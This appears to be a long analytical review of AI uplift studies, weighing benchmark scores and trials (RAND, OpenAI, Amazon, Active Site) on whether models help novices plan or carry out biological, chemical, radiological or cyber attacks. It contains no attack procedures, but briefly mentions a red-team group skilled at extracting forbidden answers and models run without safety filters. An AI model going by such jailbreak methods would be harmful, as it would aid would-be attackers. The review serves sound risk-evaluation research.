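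Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. It also points out that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort. But better memory can't be the whole explanation. With similar help, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, even though it played the public games, which are easier than the private ones Astra played.

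TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra is also the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. The table lists the ARC-AGI-3 scores alongside cyber scores that the software developer Simon Willison collected at Astra's launch. OpenAI measured most of the cyber scores itself. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test how well a model can exploit software flaws.

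| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 100% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached most of Astra's score on both cyber tests but only an eighth of its score on the games. This supports the reply, and the comparison is closer than the one for o3 because both models came from the same company within a few months. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 times out of 12, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. A model can evidently do well on separate exploits and still be unable to carry out a long attack.

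Later models have kept both the knowledge and the high risk ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. The evidence on other companies' models is less complete. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published ARC-AGI-3 result when Astra came out. Its successor, Fable 5.2, led a general index of AI ability in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but such an index doesn't measure how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game.

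The sceptic who judges AI by how efficiently it learns can no longer use ARC-AGI-3 to show that a system like Astra learns badly. She could reply that the benchmark is too easy. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that it is "not claiming" Astra is AGI. She could also suspect that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, in which case some of the score would reflect stored skill. Either reply might be correct, but she would still need a different measure to support her case.

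The reply to her has also changed. In 2025 it described the leading models, which knew a great deal and learned poorly but might be dangerous anyway. By late 2026 it had become conditional: if a system has expert knowledge and learns poorly, it can still help a malicious person. Evidence from Astra can't test that claim, because when Astra helps somebody there is no way to tell whether stored expertise or quick learning made the difference. Models from 2025 provide a much better test. The claim also still matters somewhat in practice, since people can keep using older and cheaper models after the best ones have improved.

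### Is an expert answer stored or reasoned?

Even the comparison for o3 assumes that the virology test measures stored expertise, which is debatable. The test's questions are about troubleshooting, and o3 reasons before it answers, so it may have worked out many of its answers instead of recalling them. If so, the test partly measures fluid intelligence, and o3 is not a clear example of a system with stored expertise but without fluid intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* presents Mitchell's view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. They also have no standard way to tell a recalled answer from a reasoned one.

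The objection is partly correct, because o3 almost certainly didn't score 43.8% by recall alone. But reasoning can be a practised skill. An experienced mechanic who traces a rattle to a loose heat shield is reasoning, even though she has followed the same steps a hundred times. That counts as crystallized expertise as defined here, since she isn't learning anything new. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work in much the same way: they still depend on task-specific training, but they now train on chains of reasoning for each task instead of on the task data itself. This would explain how a model could reason well about viruses but fail at coloured-grid tasks that an ordinary person can solve.

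It also makes little difference to someone misusing an assistant whether it remembered a good answer or derived it, but the distinction helps predict where the assistant will stop giving good answers. According to the foundation, reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where training can check their answers exactly. Much of hacking meets both conditions, and a computer can test in seconds whether an exploit works. In virology, the model may have plenty of knowledge, but checking an answer often takes days or weeks of laboratory work. The reasoning of these models is therefore likely to be more dependable in cyber attacks than in biology, even when their test scores look expert in both.

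## How much do AI systems help novices with planning and written tasks?

A model can outscore virologists on a test and still be little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. In the safest kind of uplift experiment, participants only answer questions or draft a plan of attack in writing, so the results apply only to the knowledge steps of an attack.

### Trials with the models of 2023

In a RAND Corporation study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 small teams play attackers. The main comparison used 12 three-person teams across four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two LLMs from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack. Eight specialists in biology or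 security then scored the plans for feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9.

Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the LLMs made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in about 64% of such trials. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with an LLM, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain.

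The chat logs suggest why the LLMs helped so little. One model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team that was pleased with the information it got from this model received the lowest score of the 12.

Each of these teams had some relevant research experience, so they were not novices. RAND added two teams without much knowledge of biology or LLMs. Both had an LLM, but their plans came last and third from last of all 15. No equally inexperienced team worked with the internet alone, so it's impossible to know whether the LLM helped them. RAND also added a team skilled at getting models to answer forbidden questions. It scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues credit its careful reading of scientific papers rather than the LLM. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than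 whether it had an LLM.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial that supplied the data for Walsh's simulation. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

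The experts may have gained more than the students because of their expertise, or because only they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The larger gain therefore doesn't establish that people need expertise to use an LLM well. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. With 25 people in each condition, the trial could only detect very large effects.

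OpenAI also found from the participants' search records that papers with step-by-step methods were easier to find than it had expected, even for quite dangerous agents.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both trials were too limited to treat as conclusive and that people should use them to design better research. This seems right, particularly about RAND's claim that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of LLMs, which its trial was too small to support.

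### Larger gains with the models of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a much bigger effect from a planning trial on acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists the result as a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Each condition had only 8 to 10 people, and the ratios are listed without a significance test. The ratios also don't show how good the plans were.

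*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic counted the result among its reasons for placing Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. The paper's own study tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks either with LLMs or with only the internet. Those with LLMs could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the answers. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours.

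The headline result is that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with LLMs still got more than four fifths of their answers wrong.

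Novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. In the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 beat most virologists, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with LLMs, while expert virologists with the internet scored 22.2%. On a similar test about dangerous human pathogens, the same three groups scored 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. The exception was general molecular biology, where novices with LLMs scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

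The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, however, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to 90. So a novice with good LLMs and plenty of time can do better than a specialist with less time and no LLMs. A specialist with the same time, or the same LLMs, might well have stayed ahead.

### When the user makes the answer worse

LLMs alone often did better than the novices who used them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% on its own, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but a novice who overrules an LLM on virology will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

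This counts against the third premise, that the user supplies whatever adaptation is needed, because many of these users made the model's answers worse, at least on written tasks. They were also poor judges of their own success. When assisted novices were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident novices without LLMs. Someone acting on such a plan would have little idea which parts to distrust.

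The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on less structured tasks. But a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the novices contributed anything of their own.

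The LLMs gave no advantage on one task set, a long virology design exercise. Participants without them averaged 58.2%, and those with them averaged 53.4%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, which Zhang and colleagues think meant that participants mainly had to read rather than search. If they're right, some of the gain on other tasks came from the LLMs' ability to find and digest the relevant literature, and that gain would be smaller if the people working without LLMs were better informed. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise, and models sometimes refused to help, either of which could also explain the result.

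### Writing a plan and improving one

Writing a plan tests whether novices can put information together better than answering a list of questions does, because the list already tells them what to ask. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, published by far the largest planning trial so far, with about 527 participants across four domains (the group sizes add up to 531). They tested an unreleased model, which they do not name.

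Participants in the chemical, biological and radiological studies needed to have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The nuclear study did not require any coursework. Each scenario specified a fictional attacker, a dangerous agent, a target and a budget, and participants had to plan the rest. Three scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000 who was trying to obtain material for a bomb and move it across a border, so that study did not test whether anyone could build a bomb.

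In each domain, Gupta and colleagues divided the participants into three groups:

- A control group wrote plans with a conventional search engine and then went home.
- An assisted group wrote plans with the model from the start.
- A crossover group wrote plans with the search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second.

They could therefore estimate two effects separately. *Generative uplift* is how much the model improves the new plans people write, estimated by comparing the assisted group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is how much a plan improves when its author revises it with the model.

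The distinction matters because a beginner with no plan needs help writing one, while a more persistent would-be attacker may already have a draft with a few serious mistakes. In at least one domain, the model produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions on the two tests, so a study that used only one of them would have been misleading about what the model could do.

At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Technical experts judged whether each stage was correct, complete and likely to work, and operational experts judged matters such as the chance of getting caught. Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if the gain on some measure was statistically significant and was at least 10% of the scale, both in writing plans and in revising them.

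The table gives the main results. The likelihoods are the experts' average estimates of the chance that an assisted plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear case, the material.

| Domain | Assisted plans rated expert-level | Likelihood of delivery, technical experts | Likelihood of delivery, operational experts | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 23% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 25% | No |
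| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 25% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 14% | No |

### Expert-level plans without material uplift

Experts rated 69% of the assisted chemical plans as expert-level, but the trial found no material uplift in chemistry. Both findings can hold because the experts applied that rating only to plans written or revised with the model, and nobody knows how many plans from the search-engine group would have earned it. If, hypothetically, 65% of those would have, the model would have added only 4 percentage points. Radiological plans were rated expert-level almost as often, at 68%, but the trial did find material uplift for them, so the rating is a poor guide to how much the model added.

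The rating and the uplift measures also assess different qualities. To count as expert-level, the instruction had to match what an experienced teacher with a doctorate would give in accuracy, clarity and depth. An attack plan can contain excellent instruction on most points and still fail because of one bad stage. The technical experts thought the average biological plan had only a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, even with the model's help.

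Finally, a finding of "no material uplift" can still include some uplift. In chemistry, the operational side of plans improved when people used the model to revise existing plans but not when they used it to write new ones, so the gain didn't count as material. The 10% rule can also exclude changes that most people would consider important. If a model raised the chance of success from 5% to 14%, the chance would nearly triple, but the gain of 9 percentage points wouldn't count.

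The revision test may instead overstate the model's effect, because no group revised its plans without the model. The crossover group had four extra hours on the second day, and most people can improve a draft in that time with only a search engine. Part of any revisionist uplift may therefore come from the extra time. The comparison of new plans doesn't have this problem, and the radiological result is the most convincing positive finding in the trial because it had to pass that test too.

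The trial could also have missed some uplift. Everyone got a sample plan and a form that led them through the stages of an attack, which a real attacker would have to work out. This probably helped the people without the model more. Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with a completed degree in the field, reasoning that they could already plan an attack. But a biology graduate who has never worked with a dangerous pathogen falls between novice and expert, and could gain the most from a model.

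Amazon developed the model, ran the trial and chose the thresholds, with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Blind scoring gives some protection against bias, and Amazon did publish a result that was unfavorable to its own model. It then trained the model further and tightened its content filters. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested, but it doesn't publish the scores from that test.

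Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the likelihoods are only experts' opinions of documents, and those opinions differed widely. For assisted biological plans, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. The differences between assisted and unassisted plans are more trustworthy than the likelihoods themselves, because the same kinds of expert scored both without knowing which was which.

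Differences between the two studies may explain why the effect in biology was small while Zhang and colleagues found large gains. The studies used different models, and Amazon's participants had already studied some biology. The difference in task may also matter. An LLM can answer a well-posed question for a person who understands very little, but planning requires that person to notice what is missing. That would fit a non-fluid assistant whose users have to supply direction, though neither study tested this directly.

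### When the comparison group also has AI

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection that relied even less on the question-setter. Twenty people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten could consult only Reflection's model Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert scored their plans against 14 weighted elements.

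The trial provides almost no evidence about which model is more dangerous, because one person's score accounts for most of the difference between the averages. Kimi K3's ten users averaged 6.6 points and Beam's ten averaged 0.4, but eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. A single Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

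A model can score well on a test without helping people write a useful plan. Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, the highest of 13 models and about twice the expert reference score, yet nearly everyone who planned with it earned no points. Refusals may be part of the reason, because Beam declines more dangerous biology requests than most of its competitors, including Kimi K3.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. That is a reasonable inference for most of the participants, even without a no-AI group, because someone who scores zero with a model can't have gained many points from it. The conclusion is less certain for the Kimi user who scored 56 points. One high score among ten people is compatible with a true rate of high scores anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, and a rare success could matter a lot if many people try. The study also had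 no internet-only comparison group, so it can't show how much of the 56 came from the model.

Reflection chose its baseline to answer a different question, whether releasing Beam would add danger when Kimi K3 is already available. Comparing the two models makes sense for that decision, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it privately, so it will remain available whatever Reflection does. The argument would be weaker if the baseline were a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could still restrict or withdraw it.

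The traditional baseline, in which participants work without AI, is becoming artificial. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group how to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report on a laboratory trial, describes blocking LLMs on participants' computers and on the network. Hardly anyone planning an attack today would work under such conditions. But this baseline is still the right one for measuring how much AI has added overall, and answering the efficiency-based sceptic requires that measurement.

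Comparing each new model with a baseline that includes earlier AI can hide the total uplift from AI. Suppose five models are released in turn, and each raises a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the one before. Each developer could truthfully report a small uplift over what was already available, but by the fifth release the novice's chance would be about two and a half times what it was without AI (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

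## Does the help carry over to the laboratory?

Someone with a good written plan for a biological weapon still has to do all the laboratory work. Wet-lab studies test whether an AI system also helps with that work by having participants do physical laboratory tasks. Researchers have run only one large study of this kind. It found much less benefit than experts had predicted, and a later analysis attributes part of the shortfall to bad advice from the models.

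### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each weekday over eight weeks. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, most were undergraduates, half came from biological sciences, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, which had outscored most virologists on the troubleshooting test. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

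The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. The first task was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA.

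Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with LLMs completed the whole core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet.

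| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |

The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture, where the P-value just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The tests are one-sided, meaning they look only for an improvement with LLMs, and a two-sided test would roughly double the P-value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But excluding dropouts can bias a randomized comparison, and with this many tasks, one may reach significance by chance. LLM users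 also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. This is decent evidence that LLMs helped novices grow cells, though more than half of the internet group also succeeded.

After seeing the results, the researchers decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% chance that LLMs help at all. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on computer-based tasks rose about 3.5-fold (4.16-fold in odds), which is above that range.

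LLM users also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people who start well will raise every later count. Some steps record only that a person began the task or asked for materials. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people progress. The most likely benefit was therefore in getting started, which matters more to someone with months to spare than to a participant in a time-limited trial.

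### What four successes against five can tell us

So few people completed the core sequence that the comparison between the groups is very fragile. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 76 people in each group and about 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more LLM users had finished, their group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

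The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the sequence. Biology experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At rates like those the researchers assumed, 75 people per group would have been plenty. At the actual rates, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. If LLMs doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would fail to detect it nearly two times in three. Doubled odds would mean nine or ten successes with LLMs against five without, and chance could easily produce or hide such a gap. For tripled odds, the power was still only 73%.

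The main result is more informative about absolute uplift than about relative uplift. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLM users might have been a quarter as likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. In percentage points, however, the interval runs from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. It also falls short of the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario of a more capable future system, although his scenario was about science graduates. (Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors.)

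Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps would have underestimated how many people completed the whole sequence. Nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so completing the sequence meant succeeding at both DNA assembly and virus production. In the internet group, 14 people did the first and nine did the second. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 76 × (14/76) × (9/76), or between one and two people, would have done both. Five did. The gap was smaller in the LLM group, with about two expected and four observed. Evidently the same capable or persistent people tended to succeed at both tasks, as Righetti's reviewers had suspected would happen in a real attack.

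Many experts had expected a larger effect. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and had seen one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to keep much of any laboratory gain from increasing the risk.

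### Did the novices supply the reasoning?

One of the trial's secondary analyses bears unusually directly on the third premise, that the user supplies the adaptation a non-fluid assistant lacks. At the end of the study, 127 participants took Raven's 2, a standard nonverbal test of fluid intelligence that involves working out the rule behind a pattern of shapes and picking the missing piece. The researchers compared the scores with success in cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to analyse.

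A reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.95 times the odds of success in the internet group (95% interval 1.11 to 3.44) and 1.84 times the odds in the LLM group (0.94 to 3.62). That difference in score would raise a 55% chance of success to about 70% without LLMs, and a 69% chance to about 80% with them.

The two estimates are almost the same, so the fact that only the first is statistically significant doesn't show that LLMs made reasoning ability less important. The proper comparison divides one odds ratio by the other, which gives 0.94, with an interval from 0.39 to 2.27. At the low end, good reasoners would have had no advantage once they had an LLM, and at the high end, their advantage would have more than doubled. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether an LLM replaces the user's reasoning, makes it more valuable or leaves its value unchanged.

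The association is clearer when both groups are pooled (1.91, interval 1.24 to 2.94). Prior experience of biology hardly predicted success, which isn't surprising because everyone had so little of it. How much people used the LLMs didn't clearly predict success either. The best reading is that novices still needed fluid reasoning even with an expert assistant, and that those with more of it did better. This fits the third premise, and it also suggests that an assistant will help less when the user has little fluid ability.

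This is a correlation, however. Better reasoners may have been better educated or more patient. The test also came at the end, so eight weeks of success or failure may have affected how hard people tried on it. Most participants who dropped out never took it. The participants averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population, so the result is weak evidence about people of ordinary ability.

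A test score also doesn't show what people used their reasoning for. They might have used it to diagnose an unexpected failure, which is what the third premise is about, or equally to follow difficult instructions or plan their week. A direct test of the premise would introduce a fault that no instructions cover and record who recovers from it, with and without AI.

### Reasons the trial could mislead in either direction

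Participants had four hours of training in how to use LLMs, and many seem to have used them badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help a model diagnose it. It is unclear how much they lost by not doing so, because uploading more images didn't predict success in cell culture. The METR article argues that such trials might underestimate the help available in practice, because people take time to learn what a model can do and outside developers take months to build tools around it.

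Participants also had advantages that an attacker would lack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. Nobody had to set up equipment in secret or carry a single project from beginning to end. Without these advantages, an attacker would be less likely to succeed with or without AI, and it's hard to say how the ratio between those two chances would change.

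Between the second week and the eighth, people in the LLM group grew less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group grew more convinced that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. One explanation is that video conveys tacit knowledge better than text does. Another is that the LLMs' text was often wrong. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

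### Wrong designs and clumsy hands

DNA assembly was the only task in which the LLM group did slightly worse. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. They could do this on a screen, so one would expect an LLM to help most with this part of the task.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the LLM group requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so it looked as though 44 people had started with a sound design and failed in the laboratory, which would make hands-on skill the main obstacle.

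Researchers at RAND and at SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the virology test, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that many of the 56 had ordered several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. They reclassified everyone by what he or she used in the last attempt:

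- 60 people requested materials.
- 33 of them used the right pieces.
- 29 of those also used a method that could work.
- 12 of those succeeded.

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a design that could not have worked, however skilled they were at lab work. Among those with a workable design, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original coding.

Rodriguez and colleagues give 41% as the upper limit on the hands-on success rate. Some of the people with bad designs would also have made mistakes at the bench, probably more often than the others, given how the successes clustered. If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the LLM group, well above the internet group's 18%. Even then, no more than 18% of the LLM group could have completed the core sequence, because only 14 people in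 it produced the virus.

The recoded figures are for the LLM group, so they don't show that LLMs led people into more design errors than web searches did. In the original trial, LLM users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but requested correct materials at a similar rate. That comparison is less informative than it seemed, because the recoding shows that a correct request often preceded a wrong choice.

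The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. But the users were partly responsible, because the models of 2025 were much more likely than later ones to answer poorly written questions badly. A trained biologist would have asked better questions and might have noticed when an answer made no sense.

The participants also failed to recover from the error. They could have their assembled DNA checked within a day and try again as often as they liked, yet 27 people were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. Some of them probably never produced anything worth checking. Even so, this is poor support for the third premise as applied to novices, because the premise relies on the user to respond when something goes wrong, and these users either didn't find the fault or found it too late.

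### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. In their comparison, the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and a newer model recommended the right pieces and method where an older one got both wrong. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This seems likely for DNA assembly, although better advice doesn't guarantee better results at the bench.

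The reason the older models got it wrong matters for the dispute with the efficiency-based sceptic. Joining pieces of DNA is routine work, and the standard methods almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, but this particular set of pieces was presumably new. Perhaps the models had learned the methods but couldn't apply them to an unfamiliar case, as the sceptic would predict.

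Cell culture offers some support for this view. Much the same instructions work for everyone who grows a given type of cell, and participants had little trouble getting good step-by-step advice from the LLMs. The LLM group had its best result in this task and its worst in DNA assembly, which requires advice that fits particular sequences.

But planning an assembly isn't very creative work for a molecular biologist either. She has compared sequences so often, usually with software, that the work is routine and part of her crystallized expertise, like the mechanic's search for a rattle. On this account, a model that can describe the method but not carry it out would lack a stored skill. Its failure would count against the second premise, that AI systems hold the methods at expert level, and would have little to do with fluid intelligence.

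A third possibility is that the models lacked information because some users never gave them the sequences or explained the goal properly.

Choosing among specific sequences seems to have been harder than choosing the method, since 27 people had the wrong pieces and only four had the right pieces but the wrong method (though some of the 27 may have had the wrong method too). This suggests that the problem wasn't simply a lack of facts. It is much harder to tell whether the cause was weak reasoning or an unpractised skill. The improvement in 2026 doesn't help, because newer models both know more and handle unfamiliar problems better. Separating the two explanations would require giving the 2025 models complete information and a clear question, then measuring how their accuracy changed as the cases became less standard. Failure even on standard cases would mean they lacked the skill, while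 failure only on unusual ones would favour the sceptic's explanation.

### Smaller studies and newer tests

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States suggested more benefit from AI, but it had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein, a three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance in about a quarter of such trials.

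After a second attempt, four of the five with o1 had succeeded. The paper's figures for the other group are inconsistent, with one success on the first attempt, one more on the second, and a total of three. Specialists helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show how novices would manage alone.

The study's observations are more useful than its numbers. In an early version, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Its instructions fit laboratory equipment in general but not the equipment on the bench. The volunteers mostly preferred written instructions. The red-button problem seemed to go away with o1, but they complained that its long answers slowed them down.

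Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should concentrate on detailed observation rather than statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. Active Site's experience partly supports this, since even 153 participants were too few to settle its main question. But without a randomized comparison, nobody would have known that more than half of novices can learn cell culture from the internet, and someone reading a detailed account of the LLM users alone might have credited the models with all of those users' success.

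They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, which made its result hard to interpret, because such a task works well only if the AI's effect is large. Their proposal to introduce obstacles such as mislabelled samples is more promising, because it would come close to testing the third premise directly, which the Raven's scores can't do.

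Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also reported laboratory work with novices, but the Active Site paper describes earlier studies in this area as very small, short or both. These studies add little to the estimate of uplift.

There seems to be no published wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and its co-author at METR wants researchers to run trials about twice a year to keep up. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the co-author considers the shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than money. New trials have since become more necessary, because Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that recent models have improved mainly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risk. The estimate of 1.42 therefore applies to mid-2025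 models and could be too low for current ones.

Meanwhile, developers are testing how well models reason about laboratory work without a novice involved. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which an AI system must interpret raw data from routine experiments, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Good performance would suggest that a model could help with the troubleshooting that so many of Active Site's participants failed at, provided they knew what to show it.

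*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise included in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2. The exercise, by the company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. If a model could do the same with real automated equipment, the user would need much less manual skill than the third premise assumes. But a novice in a real laboratory also has to deal with problems that the designers of a simulation didn't think to include.

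## Is hands-on know-how a barrier that written advice cannot cross?

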